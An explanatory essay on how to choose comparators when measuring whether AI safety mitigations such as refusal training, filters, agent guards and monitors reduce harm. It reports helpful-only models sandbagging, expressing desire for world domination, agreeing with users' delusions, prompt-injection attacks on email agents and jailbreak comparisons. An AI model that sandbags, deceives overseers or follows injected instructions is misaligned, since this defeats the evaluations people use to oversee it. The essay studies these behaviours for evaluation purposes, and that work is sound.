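# Choosing a comparator for claims that an AI safety measure works

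## What a claim about a safety measure compares

AI developers add measures called mitigations to their systems to reduce harm, and they publish figures to show that these mitigations work. To call a mitigation effective is to claim that harm is lower with it than it would have been without it. The claim therefore compares the protected system with a comparator, which is a second system, real or imagined, that lacks the mitigation. Many papers call the comparator the baseline. A reader cannot tell what the mitigation did from the protected system's score alone.

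Four kinds of mitigation are common. Refusal training is extra training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for pipe-bomb instructions. A filter is a separate classifier added without changing the model. It might block the pipe-bomb instructions after the model has written them but before the user receives them. An agent guard checks the actions of an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account. If an email assistant opens a message with hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the guard checks the outgoing action and stops it. A monitor reads a model's actions or reasoning and flags suspected misconduct, such as a coding agent rewriting failing tests instead of repairing the program. A monitor reduces harm only to the extent that a person or a program acts on its flags.

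### The effect of a mitigation

The effect of a mitigation is the harm rate without it minus the harm rate with it, where both rates come from the same requests, the same attackers and the same scoring:

effect = H(without) − H(with)

When the test consists of attacks, the harm rate is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that produce the harmful answer or action.

A developer can measure H(with) on the system it ships, but H(without) is counterfactual, so someone has to build or approximate the system without the measure. Medicine has a harder version of this problem. A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, so trials randomly assign patients to two groups and compare the averages. Evaluators of AI systems can often do better by sending the same prompt to two versions of a system, but this requires a version without the mitigation. An engineer can switch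 off a filter to get one, but refusal training changes the model's weights and can't be switched off. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety mitigations, which refuses no request. They concede that such a model may never have existed, since developers may train a model for refusal and other goals at once. In that case, the developer must make a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has not learned to refuse harmful ones.

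For an agent, the counterfactual is the whole sequence of events that would have occurred without the safety measure. *AgentBoundary* (2026) describes a guard that rewrites an agent's stated reasoning just before the agent acts. One rewritten thought can change the next action, what the agent then observes, and every later decision. For this reason, the paper makes no formal guarantee and states that the improvement depends on the agent and its environment and needs to be measured. A log of blocked actions is therefore a poor substitute for a run without the guard, because the agent might have abandoned a blocked action by itself, or might reach the same harm by another route after being blocked.

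Some published comparisons break the conditions in the definition (same requests, same attackers, same scoring). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals, and 31% for an established one. The new technique had 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the established one had a single scored try. If a request has a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. A mitigation would likewise look more effective than it is if its evaluators gave attackers one try against the new system and hundreds against the old one.

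The attacker's freedom to choose between attacks matters as much as the number of tries. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guards for models that take images as well as text, using eleven ways of disguising a harmful request. The average disguise succeeded against the best single guard 17 to 20% of the time. An attacker who could pick whichever disguise worked succeeded on 66% of the requests with one target model and 82% with the other. Either figure can serve as a harm rate, as long as the rate without the guard is calculated the same way.

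Scoring introduces a subtler problem, because the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful (usually another model) makes mistakes. Let t be the share of truly harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if the true rate is α, the measured rate is, on average, tα + f(1 − α). If t and f are the same for both systems, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (t − f), which is too small but has the right sign as long as the judge is better than chance. If t or f differs between the systems, the judge's errors can produce a measured effect when there is no true effect. In one of their examples, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

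Evaluators of agents also have to choose whether to count the harmful actions an agent attempts or only those it completes. In one condition of *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the model Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%, because its environment blocked the rest. An evaluator who counted attempts on one side of a comparison and completions on the other would report that harm had halved when nothing had changed. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, also has to stay fixed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four safety benchmarks under several arrangements. On average, 75.9% of responses were safe when the models were called directly and 68.6% were safe under a scaffold called map-reduce, a gap of more than seven points with no change in mitigation.

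### Three questions

Reports on safety measures often merge three questions. Did this measure cause the reduction? Is the new product safer than the old one? Is the remaining risk acceptable?

To show that a mitigation reduced harm, a developer needs a comparator that differs from the mitigated system only in the mitigation. If the developer also enlarged the model, changed the system prompt and added a filter in the same month, even careful scoring can't show how much of a fall in harm came from any one change. The comparator also needs to be described clearly. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the reporting standard for randomised medical trials, requires reports to describe both the treatment and the comparator in enough detail for others to replicate them. AI developers have been less precise. Bowen and colleagues found companies using terms such as "low-refusal"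 and "without guardrails" with no clear definition, and some of the models supposedly without guardrails still refused requests.

Customers and regulators want to know whether the new product is safer than the old one, regardless of what caused the difference. Answering that question requires comparing two complete products, each with the filters, prompts and updates that its users actually get, using attacks that nobody selected for their success against the older one. A developer can do this well and still not know which of its measures caused any improvement. A mitigation can also greatly reduce the risk from a new model that is still more dangerous than its predecessor, because the new model was more capable or more willing to begin with.

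Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how the remaining harm compares with a threshold, not on how much the measure improved safety. The developer or a regulator should state that threshold before the test. What the model could do if its defences failed also matters. Under the scheme that Bowen and colleagues propose, a model that often complies with dangerous requests may still be fit for release if it lacks dangerous capabilities, while a capable model that refuses consistently may be fit for restricted access but not for publication of its weights. They add that tests of the mitigated model give only a lower bound on the harm, since attackers keep finding new methods.

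There is little evidence on this last question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers partly on whether they show that their safeguards meet the thresholds they set for themselves. It faulted one framework for listing only "potential" assessments and not describing what evidence would be enough. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports significant disagreement about whether current safeguards are sufficient, and links uncertainty about their effectiveness to a shortage of shared metrics.

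### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer sends 100 attack requests to a new chatbot, once each, and counts 8 harmful answers. The developer then sends the same requests to five comparators and scores the answers the same way.

| Comparator | Harmful answers in 100 | New system (8 in 100), absolute change | New system, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 95 | 87 points lower | fall of 92% |
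| Previous release, as it was at launch | 30 | 22 points lower | fall of 73% |
| Same model with only a policy prompt | 12 | 4 points lower | fall of 33% |
| Previous release, after its last update | 7 | 1 point higher | rise of 14% |
| A policy of always refusing | 0 | 8 points higher | undefined |

The absolute reduction is H(without) − H(with), in percentage points. The relative reduction divides this by H(without), which gives 92% (87/95), 73% (22/30) and 33% (4/12). The relative reduction against the updated previous release is (7 − 8)/7, or −14%, which means H rises by 14%. The relative reduction against constant refusal is undefined because H(without) is zero.

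All of these figures are correct, and a press release could use any of them. The 92% is a fair measure of the combined effect of the new system's safety measures if the helpful-only model differs from it only in lacking them. The policy prompt, a written paragraph that tells the model what to decline, is an alternative measure that takes little effort. The 33% is what the developer gained by going beyond that prompt, which helps in deciding whether the extra work was worthwhile. It is not the effect of the safety training, because the prompt could have achieved part of the reduction from 95.

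The two rows for the previous release show the same product at different dates. Its developer had already reduced its figure from 30 to 7 before the new system arrived, so a user who switches to the new system today gains nothing on this test. The launch version is a fair comparator only for a claim about change since that launch.

None of the rows shows whether 8 harmful answers per 100 requests is acceptable. That rate would meet a developer's limit of 10 but exceed a limit of 1, however the older systems performed. The number of requests also matters, because a million such requests at the same rate would produce 80,000 harmful answers.

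### Absolute and relative reduction

The same relative reduction can describe very different amounts of harm. A mitigation that cuts the rate of harmful answers from 95% to 8% and one that cuts it from 0.95% to 0.08% both achieve a 92% reduction, but the first prevents 87 harmful answers per hundred attacks and the second prevents less than one. Hopewell and colleagues ask for both relative and absolute measures for any yes-or-no outcome. The companion paper, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, gives as the reason that both doctors and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see it only in relative terms. Its example of good reporting is a trial in which 31.9% of one group died or still depended on oxygen, compared with 38.2% of the other, a relative reduction of 16% and an absolute reduction of 6.3 percentage points.

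Absolute reductions depend on the risk in the untreated group, so they carry over less well than relative reductions from one population to another. For AI systems, the "population" is a set of prompts that somebody chose. A test set of crude requests, which even an unprotected model tends to decline, leaves much less room for an absolute reduction than a set of strong attacks. Reporting the harm rates with and without the safety measure lets readers calculate both the absolute and the relative reduction.

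Some test prompts are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the 160 "harmful" prompts in one large jailbreak study and found requests for tips on using adult dating apps, which don't violate the usage policies the study cited under any reasonable reading. Answering such a prompt raises a system's attack success rate even though it does no harm.

### Why over-refusal belongs beside harm

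The last row of the table, constant refusal, has the lowest harm rate but describes a useless product. The problem is visible only on harmless requests. Refusing or blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal, and constant refusal has an over-refusal rate of 100%. A mitigation's effect on over-refusal needs the same comparator as its effect on harm, so it is the over-refusal rate with the mitigation minus the rate without it.

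Real mitigations fall between the extremes, and they vary widely in how many harmless inputs they block. Zhang and colleagues added a step that transcribes the text inside an image so that a text-only guard can read it. With the guard LlamaGuard-3, this step raised the blocking of image attacks by 70 points and the blocking of harmless images by 9. With WildGuard, the increases were 84 and 69 points. Most users would choose LlamaGuard-3, even though WildGuard looks better when only attacks are counted.

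Their study also shows why researchers need to test the undefended system on harmless requests. With no guard, one target model refused 25.8% of the harmless test requests and the other refused 59.8%. Attributing all of the finished system's over-refusal to the guard would wrongly include refusals that the model makes without it.

### Testing a difference on the same prompts

Suppose the developer in the invented example wants to know whether the fall from 12 to 8 is more than luck. Both versions answered the same 100 prompts, so the evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt:

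| | Policy-prompt version harmful | Policy-prompt version safe |
|---|---|---|
| **New system harmful** | 6 | 2 |
| **New system safe** | 6 | 86 |

The two versions behaved alike on 92 prompts, so those prompts give no information about which is safer. McNemar's test uses only the 8 prompts on which they differed. The new system did worse on 2 of these and better on 6. If the versions were equally safe, each would be equally likely to do worse on any of the 8 prompts, and the chance of the new system doing worse on 2 or fewer would be (1 + 8 + 28)/256, or 0.145. Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of 0.29. Equally safe systems would produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time, so the 33% fall is weak evidence of a real difference in safety.

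Against the previous release at launch, a plausible split would be 2 prompts on which only the new system failed and 24 on which only the old one did, giving a p-value of about 0.00001. The 14% rise against the updated release is a difference of one prompt out of 100, and the test gives a p-value of 1 however many prompts the two systems disagree on. More prompts would help with the close cases. With the same proportions on 1,000 prompts, the comparison with the policy prompt would have 60 disagreements in favour of the new system and 20 against, a split that would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

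The exact calculation above is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a variant, the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In the invented case, this lowers the p-value from 0.29 to 0.18. They checked the mid-p test in 9,595 scenarios, and its false-alarm rate never exceeded the nominal 5%. The choice of test can matter when the p-value is close to 0.05. In a trial of 161 cancer patients, where 16 improved and 6 worsened, the exact test gave 0.053 and the mid-p test 0.035.

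For scores that are not just yes or no, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the same idea to the difference between two systems' scores, A and B, on each question. With n questions, the variance of the average difference is (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B))/n. If both systems tend to score low on the same questions, the covariance is positive, so pairing reduces the uncertainty without adding questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller when evaluators pair the questions and average over repeated answers.

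All of this assumes that the prompts are independent, but attack sets often contain ten rewordings of one request. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Treating each group of related prompts as one unit corrects for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does so by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. It also compares two samples from the same model. Other evaluations can easily add this check, and a test that finds a difference between the two samples should not yet be used to evaluate a mitigation.

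*AgentGuard* (2026) makes a paired comparison between a coding agent running with a guard and the same agent running without it. Reviewers classified 300 runs. In 129, the guard prevented an abnormal action that the unguarded agent took, and in 7 it introduced one that the unguarded agent did not take. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the runs cover only 100 tasks and a strict test would group them by task. The guarded agent also lost some harmless work in 55 of the 300 runs, including 29 of the 129 in which the guard improved safety.

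## The same model without its safety training

To measure the effect of refusal training, an evaluator has to find or build a version of the model that never had it. Three kinds of model can stand in for that version. One is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text, not to follow or refuse instructions. The others are a helpful-only model and a finished model whose refusals have been removed.

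Developers do not always make clear whether a model skipped safety training or went through it and then had more training to reverse it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 4.6 as models with safeguards and other harmlessness training removed, which could mean either. A model of the second kind has had two rounds of training that the first kind has not, and either round could have changed more than its refusals.

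### Why a base model is a poor stand-in

Every developer makes a base model before the finished one, and some publish it, so it is the easiest of the three to test. But comparing a chatbot with its base model measures the effect of everything the developer did in between, including the training that taught it to answer questions. Given a request for bomb instructions, a base model may repeat the request or add a second one. An evaluator who counts harmful answers will record this as a safe result, even though the model failed to answer the request rather than refusing it.

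Some base models also refuse harmful instructions. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 such instructions to the base and chat versions of three fairly small models. On average, the base versions refused 48% and the chat versions 90%. An evaluator who compared the two versions would credit the later training with a 42-point increase in refusals, while one who assumed a starting rate of zero would credit it with 90 points. The scoring looked only for stock opening phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it probably missed some of the base models' refusals.

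A base model predicts likely text, and in text where an assistant receives a criminal request, the assistant often declines. Leaked ChatGPT conversations in the training data may explain some refusals, but LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests, often by saying it didn't understand or couldn't help. The prompt also has a large effect. In a follow-up test posted below the study, Pythia, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare question-and-answer format and all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant.

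Newer base models can refuse far more. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports sending 200 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to three base models. The LLaMA model refused 47.5%, the Ministral model 29.5% and the Qwen model 97.5%. With the Qwen model as comparator, later training could raise refusals of these requests by at most 2.5 percentage points. The paper suggests that developers now build some safety into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by filtering that text or adding examples of safe behaviour.

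Some researchers deliberately add safety material to the pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant politely declines a request and explains why, and added them to the pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests base models whose pretraining included regular reflections on safety. Before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two versions with the reflections. Such a base model already contains part of the mitigation, so using it as the comparator leaves that part out of the estimated effect. Measuring the full effect would take a matched run, a second training run that differs only in the measure under test.

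Even with ordinary pretraining, a base model's rate of harmful answers can depend heavily on how each answer begins. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first few characters of each answer and let the base model Olmo-3-7B write the rest. When the answer began with "Okay" and a comma, the model gave harmful answers to 42.4% of 200 unsafe requests. When it began with a full stop, a blank line and then "Okay", the rate was 0.2%. If the safety-trained version of such a model gave harmful answers to 2% of the same requests, its training would appear to have cut the rate by about 40 percentage points compared with the first opening, but raised it by nearly 2 points compared with the second.

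Measured capability was just as unstable. The second opening raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% scored by a version trained by reward (reinforcement learning). An evaluator who tested the base model without this opening would have badly underestimated what it could do. The size of the gain depends on the model, and Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B in this way.

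### Measuring capability and compliance separately

Outsiders rarely get a helpful-only version of a commercial model, because companies keep such versions private for safety reasons. Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI faced this problem in 2025 when they assessed four leading models. They used the released versions to estimate separately what each model knew and what it was willing to do.

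The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Chem, about 400 multiple-choice questions on weapons-related chemistry. The questions are mild enough that finished models almost never refuse them, so a finished model's score can serve as a lower bound on what the same model would know without its safety training. To measure willingness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests of the kind a would-be attacker might send. They kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe, and an automatic grader scored the answers.

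| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Bowen and colleagues placed the models in a grid by capability and refusal. For illustration, they counted a score above 60% as dangerous.

| | Mostly refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
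|---|---|---|
| **Not dangerously capable** | Probably safe to release, perhaps even with published weights (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Possibly safe to release, but the developer needs better mitigations before it builds a more capable model (none of the four) |
| **Dangerously capable** | Possibly safe behind the developer's own servers, with the weights well protected (o1) | Unsafe to release until the mitigations improve (GPT-4o) |

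If the limit were 80% instead, all four models would move to the upper row. GPT-4o would then be classed as a model that complies too readily but has too little knowledge to be dangerous, and its developer would need to fix its refusals before the next model arrived. The verdict on GPT-4o therefore depends on a threshold that the researchers chose only as an example.

The grid is useful for deciding what to do with a model, but it doesn't measure what safety training achieved. The researchers didn't measure how often an unmitigated o1 would comply with the 39 requests. They defined it as complying with all of them, so the effect of o1's mitigations, 85 to 90 percentage points, depends on that assumption. The compliance figures are also rough, because a rate of 10 to 15% is only four to six answers out of 39. A model that complied with five would have a 95% confidence interval from about 6%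 to 27%. The gap between GPT-4o and the others is too wide for chance to explain easily, but the sample is too small to rank the other three on refusal.

A further test supports using a finished model's multiple-choice score. The researchers fine-tuned open Llama-3 models to be approximately helpful-only. The altered models refused much less often and kept their accuracy on the chemistry questions.

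### The safety gap

The same group later combined knowledge and willingness in one number. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as its accuracy on WMDP questions multiplied by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. The safety gap is the difference in this product between a model without its safeguards and the same model with them:

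safety gap = (accuracy × compliance) without safeguards − (accuracy × compliance) with safeguards

Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, so this comparator is a model people could actually use. The researchers tested Llama-3 models ranging in size from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while models with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%.

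The gap widened with model size in both families tested, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. This can happen even if compliance does not depend on size. In an invented example, removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in two models. The smaller, with 55% accuracy, has a gap of 0.50, and the larger, with 80% accuracy, has a gap of 0.72 because its refusals were withholding more knowledge. Testing only the finished models would miss this trend, since most scored below 0.05 regardless of size.

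Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, and with the same compliance rates its safety gap would be more than 0.2. Accuracy and compliance are also measured on different questions. A model might do well on mild multiple-choice questions but comply with dangerous requests and answer them badly, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would then be too high.

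Some of the altered models were also damaged in ways that the multiple-choice scores did not show. A judge model rated their answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals' answers. The loss was smaller in larger models, and another method of removing the safeguards caused almost none. The safety gap does not account for answer quality. An evaluator who graded the usefulness of harmful answers from the worst-affected models would underestimate what the original could do without its safeguards.

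### Flaws in helpful-only models

Developers with access to their own helpful-only models avoid much of this guesswork, but only if those models behave like the finished model minus its refusals. In 2026, researchers on two AI safety fellowship programmes, one of them Anthropic's, tested this on helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested two altered open models, Jinx (a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B) and a version of Qwen3.5 with its refusals removed after release.

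Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. When Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx complied, they often expressed regret if the user asked about it afterwards. They seem to have learned to comply without losing their underlying tendency to object.

Helpful-only Opus 4.5 showed a different problem. It sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, much more often than the finished Opus 4.5. The sandbagging test gives a model a goal, some simple arithmetic, and documents suggesting that a high score will get in the way of the goal. The finished model often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, so part of the difference may come from how the two models treat artificial scenarios. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their finished counterparts, or less.

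Other flaws made the models worse than a neutral comparator should be. Jinx suggested dangerous or criminal actions in reply to harmless questions and expressed a desire for world domination. The altered Qwen3.5 and helpful-only Sonnet 4 also showed some misalignment, though Sonnet 4's was much rarer and was mostly an expressed desire for fewer restrictions. Every model except helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 tended to agree with users who described delusions, an extreme form of sycophancy. Most of the models also kept answering harmful requests when explicitly instructed to refuse.

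Removing a model's refusals can fail to restore an earlier state, as happened with Qwen3.5. On topics sensitive to the Chinese government, the original model refused about 21% of questions and answered 72.5% from the government's point of view. The version without refusals took that point of view in 96.5% of its answers. Removing the refusals mostly exposed more of the slant that the original already had.

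To find out where such problems come from, the researchers made their own helpful-only models by training Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, along with mathematics problems to preserve general ability. Misalignment appeared and generally grew during training, and the models were also sycophantic and hard to steer.

Any fine-tuning might have this effect, so the researchers ran a control in which they replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of benign data. The control models still refused harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment. This is good evidence that the compliance data caused the effect, rather than extra training in general. However, the control used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, while the full recipe also used reinforcement learning.

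Starting from a base model did not avoid the problem. The researchers used only mathematics transcripts to teach base models to follow instructions, yet some of the resulting models often refused harmful requests without having been trained to. Adding the compliance examples to this training often caused more misalignment than the same examples caused in a finished model.

Much of the damage was avoidable. The researchers wrote a description of a coherent helpful-only character and trained models on questions about it and, in one version, also on invented documents about it. These models complied with harmful requests as readily as before but were less misaligned, expressed less regret and were better at obeying an instruction to refuse. They still often agreed with deluded users. The models also trained on the documents sandbagged significantly more than the others, sometimes after imagining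 a goal nobody had given them.

### How the flaws bias the estimate

A flaw in the helpful-only model affects just the harm rate measured without safety training, so the direction of the error is usually predictable.

| Flaw in the comparator | Distortion | Estimated effect of safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover refusals | Too few harmful answers | Too small |
| Sandbagging | Too little apparent skill | Too small, where harm depends on skill |
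| Lower answer quality | Harmful answers less useful | Too small, where harm depends on skill |
| Misalignment from compliance training | Too much unprompted harm | Too large |
| Sycophancy from compliance training | Too much agreement with delusions | Too large |
| Ignoring instructions to refuse | Too much harm under a policy prompt | Too large, compared with that prompt |

The helpful-only version of the invented chatbot gave 95 harmful answers to 100 attacks, and the finished system gave 8. If leftover training had made the helpful-only version refuse 15 more requests, the measured effect would have been 72 points instead of 87. The relative reduction would have fallen only from 92% to 90%.

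Leftover refusals are a bigger problem in capability tests, where a refused question usually counts as a wrong answer. A model that could correctly answer 70% of a set of dangerous questions, but refuses 15% of the set regardless of difficulty, will score 59.5%. That is below Bowen and colleagues' illustrative 60% limit, so the model would be classed as not dangerously capable.

Sandbagging also makes a model look harmless, and it's harder to notice because the model appears to try. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version fell well short of the capability needed to run an influence operation by itself, while the fully trained model refused to take part. That would put Opus 5 in the safest cell of the grid for this one task, but only if the helpful-only version did its best. The sandbagging results for Opus 4.5 are a reason to check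 this, though they don't show that the helpful-only version of Opus 5 held back.

Misalignment and sycophancy in the helpful-only model have the opposite effect and can make safety training look more effective than it is. They make little difference on direct requests for harmful help, because a helpful-only model complies with nearly all of them anyway, but they matter in tests of what a model does unprompted. If a helpful-only model recommends a crime in reply to 10% of harmless questions and the finished model never does, it would be wrong to credit safety training with a 10-point improvement, because the training that created the comparator may have caused all of the 10%.

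Developers have good reason to compare safety training with a written policy prompt, which takes little effort to write, and the last row of the table affects that comparison. The natural way to test the prompt alone is to give it to a helpful-only model. If that model doesn't follow the prompt because it was trained to comply with every request, the prompt will look useless and the safety training will look better than it is.

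One model can have several of these errors, and they may not cancel out. Two easy checks would catch several of them. The evaluator can report how often the helpful-only model refuses the test requests, rather than assume it never does. The evaluator can also compare the two models on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, where Bowen and colleagues expect a true pre-mitigation model to do at least as well as the finished one. If the helpful-only model does worse on these tasks, its test results probably understate the harm too. This second check would miss a model that sandbags only on dangerous subjects.

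### When the alternative is a search engine

Even a perfect helpful-only model answers a limited question, which is how many more harmful answers the system would give without its safety training. A person whose request a chatbot refuses can still use a search engine, a library or a video site. If refusals work perfectly and the person falls back on the internet, the harm that they avert is

harm averted = success rate with the unmitigated model − success rate with the internet alone

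where success means that the person manages to do the harmful thing. Estimating the second term requires a group of people who have the internet but no AI model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that used a harmless virus and stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

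Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded. The AI group did better on most individual tasks, and its largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Its members also got further through the intermediate steps. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, AI access multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by an estimated 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

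That estimate implies a success rate of about 8.7% with AI, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. Perfect refusals would then prevent about 2 successes per 100 novices who tried, though the interval runs from about 2 fewer successes with AI to about 9 more. The same refusals could reduce a chatbot's harmful answers from 95 per 100 requests to none. Both results would be correct, but a reader who saw only the drop in harmful answers would greatly overestimate how many successes the refusals prevented.

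The trial can't show that AI models add nothing. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They also used ordinary models with the safety classifiers switched off, which kept whatever refusal training they had. If those models declined some requests or gave cautious answers, helpful-only versions would have helped more. The results apply to novices using models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as a worst-case estimate. Even a small rise in the success rate could matter a lot if a single success could start an epidemic.

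How much help refusals withhold may also depend on the type of task. Scale Labs, the research arm of the AI company Scale, studied biology tasks that people can do at a computer, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers. Novices with AI models consistently beat a group limited to internet search, and on several benchmarks they also beat trained experts. Refusals might therefore withhold a good deal of help with planning and analysis from a novice who would still fail at laboratory work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

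## Training runs that differ only in the safety measure

A matched run avoids the side effects of making a helpful-only model. The developer trains two models from the same starting point, with the same data, compute and settings, except for one change. If the measure is a set of refusal examples, one model trains on them and the other on the same amount of ordinary material. Apart from chance, any difference in the models' behaviour comes from that change.

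For a safety measure built into training, comparing runs that differ only in that measure isolates its effect better than any other comparison. A base model lacks all the later training, and a previous release usually differs in many ways. The benign-data control for the home-made helpful-only models worked on the same principle, since it replaced only the compliance examples.

The estimate depends on the rest of the training recipe. In an invented example, a model with no safety measures gives 90 harmful answers to 100 attacks. Refusal training alone reduces the number to 20, data filtering alone reduces it to 25, and both together reduce it to 10. Refusal training therefore prevents 70 harmful answers in an unfiltered model but only 15 in a filtered one. Both figures are correct, so a developer should report which other measures the two runs shared.

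### Keeping everything else the same

Removing data from a training run also shortens the run, unless the developer replaces the data. Using new text adds a second change, and repeating some of the remaining text means the model trains on it twice. Researchers usually choose whichever change seems least likely to matter. Some comparisons match the training data exactly. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which adds written reflections to pretraining data, two versions of the model train on the same tokens and differ in when the reflections appear.

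The result can also depend on the training stage at which researchers compare the models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models pretrained on unfiltered data with models pretrained on data filtered to remove text about AI, after adding examples of well-behaved AI to both datasets. Filtering gave the base models a marginal advantage on tests of misalignment, but the gap largely disappeared after post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. A developer who tested only the base models would overestimate how much filtering benefits users of the finished model.

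Two runs of an identical recipe can produce different models, because training involves random choices such as the order of the data. If repeating a recipe shifts the harm rate with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points, even if the measure does nothing. A gap of 5 points would therefore be weak evidence that the measure had an effect. McNemar's test would not reveal this, because it only tests whether two particular models differ, and more prompts would only make that result more certain. To find out whether the recipe caused the difference, the developer needs several runs of each kind or an estimate of the variation from earlier runs.

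### Cost and secrecy

For a measure applied in pretraining, training the comparator can take far more compute than applying the measure. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained models with and without text on dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they estimate that the classifier in their filter used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. Another full run for comparison would therefore use about 120 times as much compute as the classifier.

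Developers can reduce the cost by splitting one run into two at the point where the measure begins. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the ordinary model and the version with late reflections are identical until the last stage of pretraining, so they can share the earlier training. A developer could also train a model on filtered data and then train it on the material that was removed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that this would be reasonably efficient for a developer, though still expensive for an attacker. The resulting model would only approximate one trained without filtering, because it would see the dangerous material last.

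Frontier developers seldom publish matched runs, and cost is probably only part of the reason. They change many parts of the training recipe at once, and a capable model trained without the safety measure is dangerous to keep. Publishing the comparison would also reveal something about the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they evaluated the result.

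### Refusals and safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI published a matched pair for a safety measure applied in post-training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compares ordinary refusal training with a method that evaluates the answer rather than the apparent intent of the request. In the paper's example, OpenAI's model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge but refused a blunter request for the same information.

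The new method, safe-completion training, begins with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the scores:

reward = h × s

A very helpful answer that seriously violates the policy might score 0.9 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with useful alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The scoring therefore rewards the model for finding something safe to offer.

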